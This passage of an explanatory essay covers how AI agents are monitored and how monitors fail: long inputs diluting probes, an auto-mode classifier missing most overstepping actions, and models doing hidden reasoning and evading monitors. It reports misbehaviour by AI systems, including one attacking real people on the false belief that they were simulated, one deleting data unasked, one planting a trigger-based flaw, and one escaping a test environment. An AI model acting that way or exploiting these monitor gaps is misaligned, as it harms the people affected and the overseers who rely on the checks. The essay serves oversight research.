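An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but not whether the detector has become less accurate. The new prompts in Leong's tests were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm by giving the harmful prompts higher scores. An influx of harmless new customers could also set it off. In the toxic-comment experiment, comparing all the scores might have revealed the drop in confidence, but it wouldn't have shown that the classifier was now guessing. Sahoo and colleagues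 point out that detecting this requires new cases with known answers.

After an alarm, it therefore makes sense to move some reviews from flagged records to a random sample of recent ones. Random audits work well here because the change is probably large. If 20% of the records are of a new kind, 100 audits will include about 20 of them, which is enough to see what they are and whether the detector handles them properly.

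### Correcting the machine's totals

Sometimes a company needs to know how common a problem is, without finding every case. It could have people label a random sample, but a small sample gives an imprecise answer. It could instead count the machine's labels on all the records, but then any bias in the machine goes straight into the total. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two by using the human labels to measure the machine's bias and then subtracting it:

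estimate = machine's average on all records − average of (machine's label − human label) on the audited records

Suppose the company also wants to count minor breaches, such as missing paperwork, which are far more common than misconduct. The machine flags a breach in 12% of the million records. In a random sample of 500, the machine flags 62 records and human reviewers find breaches in 45, so the machine overcounts by 17 in 500, or 3.4 percentage points. Subtracting that from 12% gives a corrected estimate of 8.6%.

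The precision depends on how often the machine and the people disagree. Suppose they both flag 41 of the same records as breaches, so they disagree on 25 of the 500 records. The 95% margin of error is then about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the human labels alone. Without the machine, the company would need about 840 human labels to get the same precision.

Angelopoulos and colleagues found that this method reduced the number of human labels needed by very different amounts on real data. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms would take 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it. Showing that part of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared would take 21 instead of 35, and answering a question about how active certain yeast genes are would take 764 instead of 900. In every application they tried, treating the machine's labels as correct gave a margin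 of error that excluded the true value.

The method works however biased the machine is, but in its basic form it requires the audited records to come from the same distribution as the rest. If the records have changed since last month, last month's audits can't correct this month's total. The company needs new random audits for each period, or at least after each alarm.

If the machine's labels are bad enough, subtracting its errors adds more noise than its labels remove. *PPI++* (2023) points out that the original method can then be less precise than the human labels alone, and solves this by weighting the machine's labels. A weight of 1 gives the original estimate, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is right on average for any fixed weight, even if the machine is biased. So if distribution shift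 ruins the detector, it no longer saves the company any human labeling, but the company can still trust the estimate.

None of this helps much with the rare, serious misconduct. After the shift, the detector wrongly flags 400 innocent records a day and misses 90 bad ones, so it misclassifies 490 in a million. On most days, 500 random audits would include none of those errors. The correction would then be zero, and the company would estimate 410 bad records a day when there are 100. It would have to combine audits from many weeks to do better.

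The method also treats the human labels as correct. If reviewers overlook 20% of the minor breaches, the corrected total will be about 20% too low, no matter how many records they read.

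## What does this mean for monitoring AI systems?

AI companies now leave most of the monitoring of their systems to other AI systems, and people read the few records that the software selects. In the best direct comparison, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But nobody appears to have published a test in which people and automated monitors read the same complete records of an AI agent's work. The case for human review therefore rests partly on evidence about faces, essays and X-rays, and only some of that evidence applies to agents.

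An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and using other programs. The record of its work can contain the user's request, the model's written reasoning, every action and every result. Nearly all records are harmless, and some are longer than a novel.

### From millions of records to fifty a week

*Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, explains that monitoring can prevent harm by detecting worrying behaviour and triggering automated safeguards or human review. Developers usually monitor in stages. A check that uses little compute covers as much as possible, a general-purpose model looks more closely at whatever seems suspicious, and people review what remains.

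OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company disclosed in March 2026 that its monitoring system had checked tens of millions of records in five months. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than 1 in 10,000, set off a moderate-severity alert and went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of those came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which is meant for dangers such as an agent that consistently schemes. The system checked records after the agent had acted, so it could limit damage but not prevent the action.

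Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview describes two monitors built on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The first reads what agents write, including their reasoning, for most internal users. The second also reads what they were responding to. With the most common agent software, the second monitor covers a 25% sample of the exchanges in which the agent takes an action, plus everything the first flagged. Most records contain many actions, so this monitor checks at least part of most records. For a record with 10 actions, the chance that it checks at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%.

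Each monitor flags about 1% of the internal traffic it reads. For the second monitor, a filter then discards 95% of the flags, so about 50 would remain from every 100,000 exchanges. Software summarises the remaining records and ranks them by how worrying they are. Researchers read about 50 records a week from both monitors. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of records, but people presumably read a tiny share.

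A bad case can get lost at any stage. To test the later stages, Anthropic took five records from an exercise in which people had deliberately produced harmful behaviour and mixed them into a day's ordinary traffic. Four reached the top of the queue. With so few records, the true share of such cases that reach the top could be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%, and Anthropic regularly changes the filters without measuring how many bad cases they now discard. In real use, the monitors flagged two incidents in which the model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither reached a researcher this way, and even a reviewer who read the whole queue perfectly would have missed both. Anthropic thinks this happened because the filter prioritised other dangers.

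Another method is to have the model check itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the text. Claude also gives each conversation a priority for human review. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those with high priority. These figures don't account for misuse that the stronger classifier also missed, but the paper reports that the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't found.

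### Checks before an agent acts

Some harm can't be undone, so Claude Code also uses a classifier to review each action before it runs, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. The blog gu-log (2026) reproduces the error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
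| Missed, of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The first row counts false alarms. The second stage removes most of them, reducing needless interruptions from 850 to about 40 per 10,000 actions, but it also clears some actions that the first stage correctly flagged. The 17% comes from only 52 examples, and the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

Users see only some of the blocked actions. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue, and the program goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic.

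If a monitoring system relies on a person to stop an agent, the agent has time to do more harm. In one OpenAI incident, cited in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped. After several of its own models reached real computer systems during tests, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an action when it detects an attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and then alerts a person (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

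### Probes on long inputs

Probes, which read a model's internal activity, are the monitors that need the least computation. The model already produces this activity when it processes a text, so a probe adds almost no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini.

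The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones, made by surrounding requests with computer code until the text had close to a million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The table shows how four probe designs and two general-purpose models performed.

| | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
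| Probe that averages over the whole text | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Probe that gives some tokens more weight | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Probe that uses the most suspicious single tokens | 10% | 0% | 82% |
| Probe that uses the most suspicious short stretch | 9% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11% | 55% | 0.2% |

Averaging fails because the harmless text outweighs the harmful part. Suppose each token in a harmful request scores 5 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. A 100-token request on its own averages 5. If the same request is surrounded by 900,000 tokens of code, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for code alone.

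Taking the highest score anywhere in the text avoids this, but a long text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause one 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. The more successful design averages over short stretches of 10 tokens and then takes the highest average:

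score = max over t of (sₜ₋₉ + … + sₜ) / 10

Here sₜ is the score of token t. The actual probe also gives more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important. One odd token can no longer trigger an alarm by itself, but a real request still stands out.

Training a probe on long prompts also worked. That probe missed 1% of long attacks, but cost 22 times as much to train. Long prompts had been out-of-distribution mostly because they were expensive to train on, and the researchers found a way to avoid that expense once they knew about the problem. Other shifts were harder to fix. The short-stretch probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of those rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%.

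Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model. They used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent the roughly 8% with middling scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error are wide, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. Sending Flash more cases eventually made the results worse. Like any system that defers only low-confidence cases, this one can't catch the probe's confident mistakes. A probe that averages across its input would give an attack buried in harmless code about the same score as harmless code alone, so the attack would probably never reach Flash.

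The experiment had no human judges, and the probes read users' requests, not agents' actions. The Gemini 2.5 models are also several generations old.

### What else changes for a monitor

General-purpose models have trouble with long records too. In Anthropic's April tests, a monitor caught 87% of the bad cases in a difficult benchmark. It caught 63% when Anthropic put 200,000 tokens of harmless material before each case, and 32% when Anthropic also put 200,000 tokens after it. Anthropic points out that the last test is less realistic, because in practice it runs the monitor many times on each record. On a set of Anthropic's own examples, the monitor still caught 87% with 400,000 harmless tokens before each one.

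Agents' records are probably getting longer. According to learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of an Anthropic study, the longest Claude Code sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Length is an even bigger problem for people. A 200,000-token record has roughly 150,000 words and would take about 10 hours to read at an ordinary pace, and much of it is code and program output, which take longer to read.

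New tasks and tools are another source of shift. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of Claude Code on four administrative jobs, such as restarting services and deleting old files. The instructions varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that overstepped the instructions, a miss rate of 81%. Anthropic's published miss rate is 17%. Auto mode also blocked 20% of the acceptable actions.

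The published figures imply that 51 of those 115 actions never reached the classifier because earlier rules had let them pass. The classifier missed 70% of the actions it did review. Another Claude model judged which actions overstepped, with some human checking, and it can be hard to say what a vague instruction permits. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since then. Even so, the difference is too large for borderline cases to explain entirely, and a company that relied on the 17% figure would have badly misjudged its risk on these jobs.

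A new tool can also bring out behaviour that earlier tests never triggered. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to insert flaws into programs, but only after it had used the same memory file across several sessions. The pre-release audit didn't detect this. Anthropic notes that the model would have been harmless in its current internal use, but that a new tool could have made it harmful. Monitoring agents in use did detect the flaws, which is a good reason to keep monitoring a model after it passes its tests.

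A new model version can affect every kind of monitor. A probe reads the internal activity of one model, so developers have to retrain or at least retest it for the next one. A monitor that reads written reasoning depends on how much of its reasoning the model writes down. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors rely on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

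Researchers at the institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. In a simulated test where a monitor read only the models' actions, recent models also evaded it more often than earlier ones had. The institute still considers monitoring useful.

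### Tests that don't look like real use

Developers measure their monitors mostly on tests, since real cases of serious misbehaviour are rare. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, those measurements may not apply to real use. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model from November 2026, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

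A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice by looking for signs of this in the model's internal activity. It found such signs in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly says how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that information, nobody can tell whether a monitor's test results are too good or too bad.

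A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a security test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A person or program that accepts the reasoning might dismiss a real attack as part of an exercise.

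Some failures happen because the monitor wasn't running, however accurate it might be. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons were inactive on these contractor chats for 11 months, until April 2026. Before the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of the records from tests run by outside companies, and only after the tests. The blog rud.is (2026) points out that Anthropic's monitoring in August still didn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters. Later that month, Anthropic said it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

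### People and monitors compared directly

The clearest comparison is Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who refused far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier blocked. The testers did worse as sessions went on, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same. The experiment tested whether people notice one bad command in the middle of other work. A specialist given an hour to read a suspicious record might do much better.

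Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. However, users may choose a different mode for risky work. The safety systems may also flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, which would lower that mode's percentage.

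OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported as a concern, and found others they hadn't reported. That is encouraging, but employees weren't searching systematically, and the comparison can't reveal problems that both they and the monitor missed.

None of this settles whether people or detectors would do better on a new kind of misbehaviour, so it matters which findings from other fields apply. The findings about human failures probably apply best, because reviewers see very few bad records and a program has often given its verdict first. Airport screeners, radiologists and users of Claude Code missed things under these conditions. The findings about detectors' failures apply too, especially their confidence on unfamiliar cases.

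The human successes carry over less well to monitoring AI systems. People spotted clumsy face swaps because they have looked at faces all their lives, and dermatologists recognised scars that the algorithms had never been shown. Nobody has comparable experience with an agent's command history. The closest parallel is the group of editors who recognised AI-written articles after years of working with such text. Engineers who use agents every day may develop a similar skill, and Anthropic says its staff know the mistakes its models commonly make. But an engineer looking for one bad record among thousands has a much harder job than those editors, since half of the short articles they read were AI-written.

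### People as the backstop

The best argument for keeping people in the process is that they can notice what nobody told the monitor to look for. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search, which relied on an AI agent, had left out a set of records. The company found those records in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation, and they contained a fourth incident.

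The search had never included those records, so no monitor had misread them. The discovery came from work done outside the monitoring system for a different purpose. User complaints and social media posts can reveal problems in the same way, and Anthropic counts both among its safeguards. People may also know facts that aren't in the record, such as whether a manager really approved a deletion, and these are broken legs in Meehl's sense.

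Reviewers usually see only the records that monitors select. Reading fifty of these a week can reveal a new problem if it resembles something the monitor already flags, but otherwise even perceptive reviewers can't catch it. Random audits would give them some chance, but mainly of finding common failures. Anthropic's researchers have spent tens of hours reading records from training and automated tests, a substantial minority of them chosen at random or by other methods that didn't depend on a model's scores. They didn't see many important misses. Anthropic doesn't say how many records this involved, so it is hard to know what rate of failure the check could have detected.

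### General-purpose models as the better readers

One argument for automated monitoring is scale. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched 481 million records. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per record, a person would need about 77 working years to review those 9.2 million records. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

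Models have advantages over human reviewers besides scale. A model doesn't get tired after 50 requests, can follow commands in programming languages that a reviewer may not know, and can answer before an action runs. General-purpose models have also improved quickly at related tasks, such as recognising AI-written text. If a better model makes a better monitor, the human lead in older comparisons is weak evidence about the next few years. Zhang and colleagues make this argument for self-assessment, since each new model is also a better assessor.

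A model that monitors itself or a close relative may share its blind spots. Language-model judges from different companies made many of the same errors on safety questions. A model that has convinced itself that its victims are simulated may also accept that excuse when it reads the record. Anthropic ran small tests of whether its models would overlook misbehaviour by copies of themselves and saw nothing worrying, though it describes the scenarios as probably not very realistic. Monitors from different developers might help if their errors differ.

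### Human review as false assurance

A more pessimistic view is that human review can do harm by making a weak system look safe. A company can truthfully say that a person approves every command, even if that person would approve nearly all the dangerous ones. Customers and regulators may then accept risks they would otherwise have questioned, and the company has less reason to improve the system.

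People can also wrongly overrule a monitor. In spring 2026, Anthropic's automated monitors were flagging faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, faster than staff could deal with them. Human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This fits the research in which people became less willing to report targets when they were rare. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

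This is a strong objection to untested human review, but a weaker argument for removing people, because an untested automated monitor can also give false assurance. The 81% miss rate on administrative jobs came from an automated check with a reassuring published figure. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems in person. A company can measure its reviewers the same way it measures its software, by planting cases and counting how many they catch, as Anthropic did with fake dangerous commands. Such figures are rare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how well AI companies oversee their agents.

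### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people for loans. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse decisions, and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

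These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, and August 2, 2028 for those that form part of regulated products such as machinery. A coding agent doesn't become high-risk just because it works on its own, so Article 14 wouldn't cover most of the monitoring described here.

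Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system acts, but it sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers must catch. Doctors who had taken a course on AI still did worse when its advice was wrong, and Anthropic's testers rarely used their power to refuse a dangerous command, so awareness and authority may not be enough. The word "effectively" leaves room for a regulator to ask for evidence that overseers catch errors. A company could provide it by planting errors and publishing how many the overseers catch.
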